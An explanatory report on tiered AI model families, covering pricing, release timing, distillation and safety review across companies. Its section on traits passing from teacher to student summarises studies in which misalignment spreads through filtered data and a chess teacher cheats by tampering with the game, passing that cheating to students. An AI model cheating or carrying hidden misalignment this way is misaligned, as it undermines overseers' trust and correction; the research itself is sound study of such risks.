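# AI model families with several tiers, and how safety review handles the differences between them

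## What model tiers are and why AI companies sell them

A model family is a group of AI models that one company releases under a common generation name. The models are divided into tiers, which differ in capability and price. For example, OpenAI announced the GPT‑5.6 family in June 2026. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) lists a flagship named Sol, "a balanced model for everyday work" named Terra, and a fast, affordable model named Luna. A flagship is the most capable tier that a company has released in a family. Luna can also use tools and carry out work in several steps, but it is less capable than the other two and costs less.

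Individuals mostly buy a monthly subscription with a usage allowance. Businesses that build a model into their own software reach it through an API, which connects one program to another, and pay by the token. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) defines tokens as the chunks of text used to measure requests and responses; a short English word is usually one token and a long one may be several. Companies quote prices per million tokens, with a higher rate for output tokens, which the model generates, than for input tokens, which the customer sends. For the current Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models discussed here, output costs five times as much as input, so comparing two models by either rate gives the same price ratio.

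### The line-ups in November 2026

Anthropic sells its Claude models in four classes, which from lowest to highest are Haiku, Sonnet, Opus and, since this year, Mythos. Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026) describes Haiku 5.5 as a small model for high-volume work such as summarization and web browsing, and Sonnet 5.5 as a faster, lower-cost complement to Opus 5.5. The Mythos class holds one underlying model under two names, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) confirms. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users. Organizations that want Mythos have to apply through a verification program.

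A higher version number does not always mean a stronger model. Fable 5.2 is stronger than Opus 5.5, and Mediasat reports that it beat Opus 5.5 on nearly every test that Anthropic ran. Anthropic still recommends Opus 5.5 for everyday tasks and calls it "our new leading model" on its Transparency Hub, so a company's "leading" model is not necessarily the most capable one it sells.

OpenAI has moved its names between tiers more. GPT‑5.6 began on 26 June as a preview for a small group of partners, and all three tiers went on general release on 9 July, according to Webteractive's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6 with Three New Models* (2026). GPT‑6 added a new top tier, Astra, in September. Franzen's *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (2026) described GPT‑6 Sol as a mid-priced model for common business tasks, although Sol had been the flagship only three months earlier. OpenAI's *Introducing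 GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* calls Sol the company's "efficient, versatile model for everyday work", which is nearly how OpenAI had described Terra in June.

Terra had no GPT‑6 version at first. OpenAI brought it back on 26 October as GPT‑6.1 Terra (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、中位AI「GPT-6.1 Terra」をAPIで公開 画像の読み取りと画面操作向け、料金は半額以下*, 2026), and it now sits between Sol and Luna. It costs half as much as GPT‑6.1 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra*. The newest release in this line-up came on 17 November, when OpenAI moved Astra and Sol to version 6.2 (Rojas, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, 2026).

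Google's family has a gap in the middle. Its fast, cheap tier is Flash, and OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* included Flash 3.8 in its comparison tables in September. The tier above Flash used to be Pro. CNA's *Google launches flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon for developers, businesses* reports that Google announced in September that it no longer planned to release Gemini 3.5 Pro, which its chief executive had promised for June, and that it released Argon on 13 October. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, presented Argon as Google's latest frontier model. The frontier is the highest capability that any model has reached or, in company usage like this, the highest that any of the company's own models has reached. Google's newest large and small models therefore belong to different generations.

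The table lists the newest model in each tier of the Claude and GPT families, and Google's flagship. The dates for the three Claude 5.5 models come from *Claude 5*, a reference page on a personal notes site, which lists Haiku 5.5's launch as October 7. The Indian Express gives the date as "Wednesday, October 8", but that Wednesday was the 7th.

| Company | Model | Released in 2026 | Dollars per million tokens, input / output | Source |
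|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | 8 / 40 | Anthropic |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | 4 / 20 | *Claude 5* for the date |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | 2 / 10 | The Indian Express for the price |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 7 October | 0.10 / 0.50 for prompts up to 100,000 tokens | The Indian Express for the price |
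| OpenAI | GPT‑6.2 Astra | 17 November | 8 / 40 | Rojas |
| OpenAI | GPT‑6.2 Sol | 17 November | 2 / 10 | Rojas |
| OpenAI | GPT‑6.1 Terra | 26 October | 1 / 5 | 日本時事新聞 |
| OpenAI | GPT‑6 Luna | 22 September | 0.10 / 0.50 | Franzen |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October | 2 / 10, doubling after 30 November | CNA |

Prices for equivalent tiers match so closely across companies that the similarity is hard to explain by chance. Haiku 5.5 costs exactly what GPT‑6 Luna had cost for two weeks, Sonnet 5.5 costs the same as GPT‑6 Sol, and GPT‑6.2 Astra arrived eight days after Fable 5.2 at the same two prices. Whatever the models cost to run, each company seems to base a tier's price on what its rival charges for the equivalent.

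### Tiers of one family arrive at different times

GPT‑5.6 is the exception in that all its tiers went on sale the same day. The three Claude 5.5 models came out over fifteen days, with the largest first. Before the 5.5 releases, customers who wanted a small Claude model were still on Haiku 4.5, whose identifier is dated 1 October 2025, while Opus and Sonnet were already at version 5.

OpenAI took longer to release all the tiers of GPT‑6. Astra began rolling out on 3 September, Sol and Luna followed on the 22nd, and Terra came more than seven weeks after Astra. By then Sol was at version 6.1, which OpenAI had introduced at its DevDay conference, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi*. The four OpenAI tiers now have three different version numbers.

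OpenAI planned to update the tiers separately. When it introduced the names in June, it said that the number stands for the generation, while Sol, Terra and Luna are "durable capability tiers that can advance on their own cadence". This lets a company release each improvement when it is ready, but it also means that a family such as GPT‑6 has no single launch date on which anyone could test all of it. A reviewer who examined Astra in early September could not have examined the version of Terra that went on sale in late October, and the Astra now on sale is a later model than the one released in September.

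The word "durable" also calls for some caution. Sol kept its name between GPT‑5.6 and GPT‑6 but was no longer the top tier, and its API price fell from $5 and $30 at the June announcement to $2 and $10 in September. A tier's name shows how a model ranks within its family at a given time, but little about its absolute ability.

### Settings that resemble tiers

Companies also vary what customers get from the same model. The reasoning effort setting, for example, controls how much computation a model uses to think before it answers. The Free Press Journal notes that Haiku 5.5 is the first Haiku model to offer it. This setting can let a lower tier outperform a higher one. Help Net Security's *GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive with 50% lower API prices* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that GPT‑6 Sol at very high effort outperformed GPT‑6 Astra at low effort on AutomationBench, a test of office workflows.

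Fast modes add only speed. Anthropic charges double for a version of Fable 5.2 that generates text up to 2.5 times as fast. OpenAI offered the same speedup for GPT‑5.6 Sol, also at double the price, and promised "no change in intelligence".

Safeguards are another setting of this kind. They are the refusal training, automatic filters, account checks and other measures a company uses to prevent misuse of a model. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 differ only in their safeguards, and Google similarly gives vetted cybersecurity defenders a version of Argon without its cyber guardrails. A list of product names will therefore show one model as two entries. *Claude 5* notes that the Claude tier list, which once ranked models by capability, now also reflects access policy.

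### Why companies sell tiers

Price is the most visible reason companies sell several tiers. Opus 5.5 costs 4 dollars per million input tokens and 20 per million output tokens. Haiku 5.5 costs one-fortieth as much, 0.10 and 0.50 dollars, for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. If a company wanted to sort a million customer letters, and each request took 2,000 input tokens and 200 output tokens, the job would cost 300 dollars with Haiku 5.5 and 12,000 with Opus 5.5. If both models sort the letters equally well, few customers will pay the difference, and many who could not justify spending 12,000 dollars will find a use for the 300-dollar service.

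The fortyfold price gap between Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5.5 is recent. Haiku 4.5 cost $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, a quarter of the price of Opus 5.5, so the gap between Anthropic's small model and Opus was only fourfold until Haiku 5.5 launched. For prompts above 100,000 tokens, Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much and the gap shrinks to eightfold, though The Free Press Journal reports that about 90 percent of requests to the earlier Haiku were below that length. OpenAI's price gap is wider, with GPT‑6.2 Astra costing 80 times as much per token as GPT‑6 Luna.

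The cost of a task depends on how many tokens it uses as well as the price per token, so comparing token prices alone can be badly misleading. Anthropic cut the short-prompt price by 90 percent from Haiku 4.5 to Haiku 5.5 but puts the average saving at around 75 percent, partly because the new model splits text into slightly more tokens. *Claude 5* cites a more striking case from Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks models. At maximum effort, Sonnet 5.5 cost 7.60 dollars per task and Opus 5.5 cost 5.98, even though Sonnet's tokens cost half as much. Sonnet also scored lower. A model with a lower token price can also use fewer tokens, which increases the saving. OpenAI, comparing its own model with a rival's, says that GPT‑6.1 Terra at full effort uses less than a third of the tokens that Opus 5.5 uses, at a quarter of the price each, which makes a task about nine times cheaper.

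Such costs add up quickly when models work for hours at a time. According to OpenAI figures reported by Help Net Security, the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 worth of tokens a day at API prices, and researchers at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 worth.

Cheaper tiers cost less partly because their models are smaller and need less computation for each token. Companies often make a smaller model by distillation, which means training it on the outputs of a larger one. But price is a poor guide to size or ability, because companies change it while the model stays the same. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced on 30 July that Luna would cost 80 percent less and Terra 20 percent less from that day. OpenAI credited years of efficiency gains, including rewritten software that had helped cut the cost of serving its model by 20 percent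 and experiments that had made token generation more than 15 percent more efficient. Those two gains do not add up to 80 percent, so the rest must have come from other savings or a lower profit margin. Google will double the price of Argon after November. A model that costs a fortieth as much as another does not have a fortieth of its capability, so safety reviewers should not infer a model's risk from its price.

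Small models also answer sooner. That matters for live customer support, where a person is waiting, and for programs that click through web pages, where each step waits for the one before. The Free Press Journal cites two early customers of Haiku 5.5. Asana, which makes project-management software, reported that delays fell by over 30 percent, and Box, a file-storage company, reported that they roughly halved compared with Haiku 4.5. OpenAI said in July that Luna matched models that had been at the frontier a year earlier, at nearly nine times their speed and about 6 percent of their cost per task. Customers can also speed up a large model by using a fast mode, but at twice its usual rate, while a small model offers speed at a low price.

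Tiers help a company share out limited computing capacity, because handling a request with a small model leaves room on its chips for requests that need the flagship. The evidence for this reason is less direct than for the others and comes from how companies arrange access. OpenAI phased in GPT‑6 Sol and Luna in ChatGPT to keep the service stable, and it held back access to an especially fast version of GPT‑5.6 Sol while it expanded capacity. Its subscription plans also steer people toward smaller models. Users of the free and the cheapest paid plan get GPT‑6 Luna in the desktop app, while Sol requires a more expensive plan, and a given allowance covers far more tasks on GPT‑6.1 Terra than on Sol or Astra. In the July announcement, OpenAI wrote that meeting demand takes "both more compute and more productive compute".

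Much of what businesses ask of AI models is simple and repetitive. Anthropic lists summaries, database queries and classification among the uses of Haiku 5.5. OpenAI's example for Terra is reading incoming invoices and entering their details into accounting software. Business Today's *OpenAI expands GPT 6 lineup with Sol and Luna models* (2026) makes the same distinction between Sol, for demanding professional work and coding, and Luna, for repeatable tasks in high volume. Buyers gain nothing from ability beyond what such a task requires. The companies are also fairly open about the limits of their lower-tier models. Anthropic, for example, still recommends Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 for complex coding work.

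A single job increasingly uses more than one tier. In the coding workflow OpenAI described in July, Sol settles the uncertain points and defines the plan, then Luna makes the specified changes and runs the tests. Anthropic markets Haiku 5.5 partly as a subagent, a model that does parts of a task for a larger model. Companies therefore have a reason to sell the small tier even to customers who already pay for the large one.

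Investors may also be part of the audience. The Indian Express links the quick succession of Claude 5.5 releases to a possible stock-market listing, for which Anthropic would want to show a wide range of customers. This is the newspaper's interpretation, and Anthropic has not stated such a motive.

### The terms of safety review

Developers publish a model's safety test results in a system card, a document that also describes the tests and the model's safeguards. Each of the Claude 5.5 models has its own. A system card usually reports where the model stands relative to one or more capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that require stronger safeguards under the company's own safety policy.

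OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds, High and Critical. By OpenAI's 2025 definitions, a model at High could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a model at Critical could open new ones. OpenAI applies the labels separately to each field of risk, including cybersecurity and biological and chemical weapons, so one model can be Critical in one field and High in another. CoinGape's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Major AI Performance Upgrades* reports that both GPT‑6.2 models are Critical in cybersecurity and High in another field. An earlier model, GPT‑5.6 Sol, found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack, but in OpenAI's tests it did not produce a complete working exploit by itself, and OpenAI placed it below Critical.

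Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to sort models by AI Safety Level, or ASL. ASL‑2 and ASL‑3 were sets of safeguards. ASL‑2 was the ordinary standard, and ASL‑3 added tighter security against theft of the model and stronger barriers to misuse, chiefly for models that might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

The current labels for chemical and biological risk, CB‑1 and CB‑2, describe what a model can do. A model meets CB‑1 if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make known chemical or biological weapons. CB‑2 concerns novel weapons, which take rare expertise and judgment to develop. Anthropic still uses the older ASL vocabulary in its Transparency Hub, where it says that it deployed Opus 5.5 "with ASL-3 protections, treating it as having CB-1 capabilities". It also treats Haiku 5.5, which is a fortieth of the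 price of Opus 5.5, as a CB‑1 model.

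## How the smaller models in a family are made

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behavior depends on billions of numbers called weights or parameters. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the network predicts text well. A company can build a cheaper tier on a smaller network, which costs less to run, or it can use the same network across tiers and vary how much computation goes into each answer.

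How a company makes a smaller model matters to safety reviewers because it determines what two tiers have in common. Tiers that a company trains separately may share little except their data, while a compressed copy of the flagship shares nearly everything with it.

### Training a smaller network from scratch

The simplest way to make a smaller model is to choose a network with fewer or narrower layers, start from random weights, and train it much like the flagship. The open Pythia models, which researchers use to study how size affects behavior, were made this way. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) point out in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that the Pythia models with 160 million and 410 million parameters differ in width and number of layers, so they cannot have started from the same weights.

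When a company trains a small model separately from the flagship, the two resemble each other because they learned from similar data. The company can start before the flagship is finished, but it has to pay for a full training run, and the small model doesn't benefit from what the large one has learned.

### Distillation

Distillation provides that help. The large model is called the teacher and the small one the student. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, then at Google, set out the standard method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They observed that the probabilities a trained network gives to wrong answers contain information. For a picture of a BMW, a good image classifier gives a small probability to "garbage truck" and a much smaller one to "carrot". An ordinary training label contains only the right answer, but the teacher's probabilities also show that a BMW looks more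 like a garbage truck than a carrot.

The network computes a score z for each possible answer. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, which is normally 1. A higher temperature flattens the probabilities without changing their order. If the teacher's scores for the three answers are 4, 2 and 0, the probabilities are as follows.

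| Answer | Teacher's score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | 4 | 0.867 | 0.665 |
| Garbage truck | 2 | 0.117 | 0.245 |
| Carrot | 0 | 0.016 | 0.090 |

The student trains to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are:

loss = (1 − a) × cross-entropy with the true label + a × T² × KL(teacher ‖ student)

The cross-entropy term is minus the logarithm of the probability that the student gives to the right answer, at temperature 1. The KL divergence compares the two models' full sets of probabilities, both at the higher temperature. It is the sum of pᵢ × log(pᵢ / qᵢ), where p is the teacher's probability and q the student's, and it is zero when they match. The weight a, between 0 and 1, balances the two terms. Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with much less weight on the cross-entropy term than on the KL term. As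 the temperature rises, the adjustments that come from the teacher's probabilities shrink roughly in proportion to 1/T². The factor T² offsets this, so changing the temperature leaves the balance between the terms roughly the same.

An untrained student that scores all three answers equally gives each a probability of one third. With a = 0.9 and T = 2, the label term is 0.1 × 1.099, or 0.110, and the teacher term is 0.9 × 4 × 0.266, or 0.958. The loss is their sum, about 1.07, and most of it comes from the teacher term. A student that reproduced the teacher's scores exactly would have a loss of 0.014.

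The student learns from the softer values how the wrong answers relate to one another. At T = 1, the teacher gives the two wrong answers a combined probability of only 13 percent, so they have little influence on training. At T = 2 they get 33 percent, and "garbage truck" is still nearly three times as likely as "carrot". Real teachers are often far more confident than this one. In handwriting recognition, a teacher might give one image of a 2 a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7, and give another 2 the reverse. Those figures show which 2s look like 3s and which look like 7s, but at T = 1 they are too small for the student to learn from.

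Hinton and colleagues tested distillation on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one that learned from the labels alone made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large one's probabilities at a temperature of 20, it made 74. Size does not fully explain the original gap, because only the large network had trained with techniques that help a model generalize. Distillation also gave the smaller network much of the benefit of those techniques.

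A language model chooses each token from a fixed vocabulary, so the same formula applies at every position in a text, with tens of thousands of possible answers instead of three. Some developers keep only the teacher's most likely tokens at each position to save storage or computation. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies the probabilities for each next token, so the training corrects the student's own mistakes. Tang and colleagues describe training on a teacher's probabilities as a common way to make smaller language models, and cite Google's open Gemma 2 models.

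### Training on text from a larger model

A developer can also have the larger model write answers, explanations or code, filter the results, and train the smaller model on them as if people had written them. This counts as distillation in the broad sense, but it requires only the larger model's text, not its internal scores, so the two models can have different vocabularies.

Text carries less information than probabilities do. The teacher in the example above would write "BMW" about 87 times in 100, "garbage truck" 12 times and "carrot" once or twice. A student would need many such samples to learn what it could learn from one set of probabilities. Companies also use synthetic data for large models, so its use doesn't show that a model is small.

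### Compressing a finished model

Two techniques make an existing model smaller. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. Tang and colleagues, for example, generated some of their training documents with a 4-bit version of Qwen3-32B, an open model with about 32 billion parameters. Its weights would take up about 64 gigabytes at 16 bits each, but only about 16 gigabytes at 4 bits. Pruning removes weights, or whole layers, that contribute little to the output. Developers usually train a pruned model further to recover lost performance, and they can use distillation for this, with the original model as the teacher.

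A compressed model starts from the large model's weights, so it should have the same skills and habits, except where the compression has damaged them.

### Selling one set of weights at several computing budgets

Two products can also be the same network using different amounts of computation per answer. OpenAI's GPT‑5.5 Pro uses the same weights as GPT‑5.5 but runs them several times in parallel on each question. If a model solves a problem 40 percent of the time, at least one of four independent attempts will be right 87 percent of the time. The actual gain is usually smaller, because real attempts often share the same mistake and the system may not pick out the right one.

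Reasoning effort works on the same principle, except that the extra computation goes into a longer chain of thought. In both cases the two products have the same knowledge and habits from training, which is the basis for using GPT‑5.5's safety results for GPT‑5.5 Pro. The products can still differ in what they achieve, since many attempts may solve a task that one attempt does not.

### How little companies disclose

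Outsiders usually cannot tell which of these methods a developer used to make a commercial tier. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes the training data as a "proprietary mix" of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and "synthetic data generated by other models". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published less than four weeks later, uses the same words. Neither description gives the model's size or identifies the models that generated the synthetic data. Sonnet 5 may have learned from a larger Claude model, from several models, or mostly from models no more capable than itself.

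OpenAI's tier names do not show whether one model descends from another either, because they only rank the models. Google used distillation for its open Gemma 2 models, so it plausibly distills Gemini Flash too, but this is not evidence about any particular version. Companies have an obvious commercial motive for this secrecy, since a training recipe is valuable to competitors. The secrecy also prevents outside reviewers from learning how a company made a small model, which they need to know because it affects what the model inherits.

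### What passes from teacher to student besides skill

A student model that imitates a teacher can pick up its faults as well as its skills. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared ordinary instruction-tuned models with models distilled from a reasoning teacher. On harmless prompts, the distilled models produced stereotypes 10.50 percent of the time, against 4.91 percent for the ordinary ones. Toxicity rose much less, from 17.72 to 20.28 percent. The distilled models were better at protecting private information. In one attack setting, they leaked it 49.70 percent of the time, against 96.53 percent for the ordinary models.

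A developer could find and remove stereotypes in the training text, but it is much harder to guard against subliminal learning, in which a trait passes through data unrelated to it (Cloud and colleagues, *Subliminal Learning*, 2025). *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) recounts how Cloud's team instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They filtered out any reference to the trait, then used the remaining data to train a student, which began as a copy of the same model without the instruction. The student chose owls as its favorite animal 48 percentage points more often than the baseline did. Students also became misaligned when trained on numbers from a teacher that the team had trained to misbehave broadly, even after the team removed numbers with negative associations.

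Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. If they do, then under certain conditions a step of training on the teacher's output, whatever its subject, moves the student's weights toward the teacher's. In their experiments, the owl preference did not pass between models with different bases, such as GPT‑4.1 and Qwen.

Other groups have since reproduced the effect, but its strength varies widely. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, trained students on 10,000 filtered number sequences each and compared them with control students whose numbers came from a teacher without the trait. When a Qwen2.5-7B teacher favored Donald Trump, its student named him in about 78 percent of answers, compared with 0.06 percent for the control.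 But some Qwen students became less likely to name their teacher's favorite animal. The effect was smaller in Google's Gemma 3 and almost absent in Ministral 8B. In one comparison, a simple statistical classifier could barely distinguish the teacher's numbers from the control numbers, so inspecting the data would have been little help.

Gisler and colleagues found that ordinary prose can also transmit a trait. Their teacher models paraphrased sentences with strict instructions to preserve the meaning, and a second model rejected unfaithful versions. A teacher that preferred dolphins raised its student's preference for them by 19.1 points, and by 18.1 points even when the sentences insulted dolphins. The effect was strong for only two of the five animals tested, and for owls it was not statistically significant.

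Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the channel is fragile. LoRA is a cheap training method that freezes a model's weights and trains a small add-on. They found that the effect was strongest with a medium-sized add-on and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. In one case, a student model named wolves 50.4 percent of the time under the prompt it had trained with and 12.9 percent with an empty one, against a baseline of 8.9 percent. Tang and colleagues later produced the effect in Pythia-160M while training all the weights, so LoRA is not essential. The dependence on the prompt is harder to dismiss, and it means that a tester who doesn't use the training prompt could miss an inherited trait.

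The most important question for product tiers is whether traits pass between models of different sizes. Tang and colleagues tested this with small open models and preferences for particular animals. Among students trained on numbers generated by the teacher, they counted those with a stronger preference than every control student, then measured how large the gain was in that group.

| Relation between teacher and student | Share of runs above every control | Median gain in those runs, in points |
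|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes (160 and 410 million parameters) | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

A shared base is therefore not necessary, but without one the effect is rare and weak. Some of the strongest results between different models came after such long training that the students got worse at language in general. This helps explain why *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between OLMo and Qwen in either direction. With OLMo as the teacher, for example, the Qwen student named dogs 5.2 percent of the time, compared with 10.1 percent before training.

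The protection weakens when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. With on-policy distillation, Tang and colleagues found transfer in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and sharing a base did not consistently increase it. The preference transferred from the Pythia model with 160 million parameters to every larger one up to 2.8 billion, but there was little transfer in the other direction. If that pattern held for commercial models, a small tier would be less exposed to its flagship's quirks than one might fear. However, these models were tiny, and a preference for bears is weak evidence of how a dangerous trait would transfer.

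*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) studied how misalignment passes from teacher to student in models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. The students started from the same aligned model as their teachers. Misalignment passed more strongly when the students wrote all the text and the teacher only scored it than when the students trained on the teacher's writing. The choice of data affected how much misalignment passed, while the teacher determined the kinds of task in which it appeared most. Distillation from an aligned teacher could also restore good behavior.

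Inherited traits may not match the teacher's exactly. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) used teachers with different favorite colors and found that students often moved toward related colors, sometimes more than toward the teacher's own, an effect it calls cross-trait transfer. A developer who knows of a fault in a flagship and tests a distilled tier only for that fault could therefore miss a related one.

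Skills can pass through unrelated data too. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a teacher to count letters and then trained a student on its answers to unrelated questions. The student's counting accuracy rose from 27.3 to 59.8 percent, compared with 95.2 percent for the teacher. Another teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. A student trained only on that teacher's numbers answered in French for 23.5 percent of such prompts and never for prompts with male names. A third teacher cheated at chess by tampering with the game, and students trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58.3 percent of games, compared with 10.9 percent for the original model.

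Each of these students started from the same base model as its teacher, and some skills did not transfer through text alone. One teacher learned to predict the output of a small random neural network. A student then trained on the teacher's word lists and other answers unrelated to that task. The student's predictions explained 38 percent of the variation in the network's output when it learned from the teacher's probabilities, and none when it learned only from the text.

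### Leaving dangerous skills out of a tier

A company can also shape a tier by choosing not to train it for certain skills. Anthropic describes Sonnet 5 as "not a model optimized for cyber capabilities" and attributes any cyber skills it has to its general ability. Axios' *Anthropic debuts Sonnet 5 for everyday work* reports that the company said it had not deliberately trained Sonnet 5 on cybersecurity tasks, and that the model had a "much lower ability" to carry out dangerous ones than the Opus models of the time.

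Anthropic says much the same of Opus 5, which it calls a general-purpose model "not specifically trained for cyber tasks". Yet Anthropic found that it exceeded Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity and fell short of Mythos 5, mainly because it was much worse at exploiting the vulnerabilities it found. So of two tiers that skipped this training, one had low cyber ability and the other had fairly high ability. Skipping the training forgoes a boost in cyber ability but does not cap it, because a model that reads and writes code well already has much of what it needs to find flaws in code. A reviewer therefore still has to measure the model's cyber ability.

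Filtering the training data is a more thorough approach, but it can fail if the model also learns from a teacher that has the skill. In an early demonstration, Hinton and colleagues removed every image of a 3 from the data they used for distillation. The student still recognized 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, and 98.6 percent of them after a single adjustment to correct its bias against answering "3". It had learned what a 3 looks like from the teacher's probabilities on images of other digits.

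So the teacher has to change. Unlearning is further training that suppresses a chosen skill, but it usually only hides the skill, and a little more training brings it back. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, found that distillation can make the removal last. They trained a model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean text and treated Korean as the unwanted skill. They also trained a comparison model without any Korean text.

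In the first experiment, researchers trained the bilingual model to imitate the outputs of the English-only one until the two behaved almost identically. They also trained a student model with random starting weights on the same outputs. Then they tried to teach Korean to both. The bilingual model relearned it quickly, while the student learned it about as slowly as the model that had never seen it. Although the two had behaved alike before the Korean training, the bilingual model still had the skill hidden in its weights. Ordinary testing may therefore not show a safety reviewer what a small amount of further training could recover.

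The researchers next used a teacher that had gone through ordinary unlearning, which is closer to what a company could do. Students with random starting weights again resisted relearning much better than the teacher did. The same was true in a second setting, where the models were meant to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division. The results were weaker when the teacher's unlearning had worked badly.

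Training a student from random weights takes a lot of computation, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model only partly, by shrinking its weights and adding random noise, and then repairing it through distillation. More damage made the removal more durable, but the repair took more computation. At its strongest setting, the method matched a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data while using 60 to 80 percent of the computation. It required labels for only 0.01 percent of the training data, whereas filtering requires checking all of it.

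Lee's experiments differ in two ways from the one in which letter counting passed through unrelated data, so the results don't necessarily conflict. In the letter-counting experiment, the teacher still had the skill and shared its weights with the student. Lee's teachers no longer displayed the unwanted skill, and the students in the main experiments started from random weights. A company that wanted to keep a dangerous skill out of a small tier would do best to copy both of Lee's conditions.

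It is uncertain how well this would work for a commercial tier. The students were the same size as their teachers, so the experiments did not test distillation into a smaller model. On Gemma-2-2B, the researchers suppressed knowledge related to biological weapons and cyberattacks. The partial method again slowed relearning, but the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell by 4.88 percent on average. Other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they trained the model too little, since the distillation used only 0.015 percent as much data as the original training. A company with a larger budget could check this, and one that already plans to distill its flagship would pay little extra to apply unlearning first.

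## How capability differs between tiers

Two tiers of the same family can score almost equally on one kind of task and very differently on another. The table compares Haiku 5.5 with Sonnet 5.5 on three tests.

| Test | Haiku 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Gap in points | Sonnet's odds of success divided by Haiku's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.1, offline subset | 72.4% | 83.9% | 11.5 | 2.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 39.2% | 70.6% | 31.4 | 3.7 |
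| Multi-stage cyber operations | 3.3% | 46.1% | 42.8 | 25 |

OSWorld tests whether a model can operate ordinary desktop programs by reading the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. Terminal-Bench tests whether it can do technical jobs, such as writing and repairing software, from a command line. Anthropic ran both tests itself, according to The Free Press Journal. The Indian Express' *Anthropic unveils Haiku 5.5, its third AI model in a month* gives Haiku's OSWorld score as 74 percent without mentioning a subset, so the figure may come from a different version of the test.

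The cyber figures come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, which also reports that Opus 5.5 completed 67.6 percent of the challenges. The article's description of the test fits CyScenarioBench, a set of long attack scenarios from the security lab Irregular. Anthropic measured offensive ability with the cybersecurity safeguards off, so users of the public models would get less help than these scores suggest. The test used a pre-release version of Haiku.

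The last column of the table uses odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, because percentages understate differences near 0 and 100. A score of 75 percent means odds of 3 to 1. Sonnet's odds of success are twice Haiku's on computer use and 25 times Haiku's on multi-stage attacks. Opus's odds on multi-stage attacks are only about 2.4 times Sonnet's, so Sonnet is much closer to Opus than to Haiku on this task.

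A single overall score hides differences between tiers in specific capabilities. Anthropic combines many tests into one capability index, on which Sonnet 5.5 scored 167.93 and Opus 5.5 scored 169.12. Yet Opus completed 47 percent more of the cyber operations than Sonnet, and Anthropic judges Sonnet "well below" Opus in its ability to help develop new chemical or biological weapons.

The difference was even larger between two Claude models on sale in June, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. R&D World (2026) collected their scores from Anthropic's system cards. The table below gives six of these scores, followed by a result from Anthropic on writing working exploits for the Firefox browser.

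| Test | What the model does | Opus 4.8 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | Operates a computer | 83.4% | 85.0% |
| BrowseComp, single agent | Finds obscure facts online | 84.3% | 88.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Works at a command line | 82.7% | 88.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixes bugs in real software | 88.6% | 95.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | Answers expert questions | 49.8% | 59.0% |
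| SWE-bench Pro | Does harder software engineering | 69.2% | 80.3% |
| Firefox 147 | Turns browser crashes into exploits | 8.8% | 88.4% |

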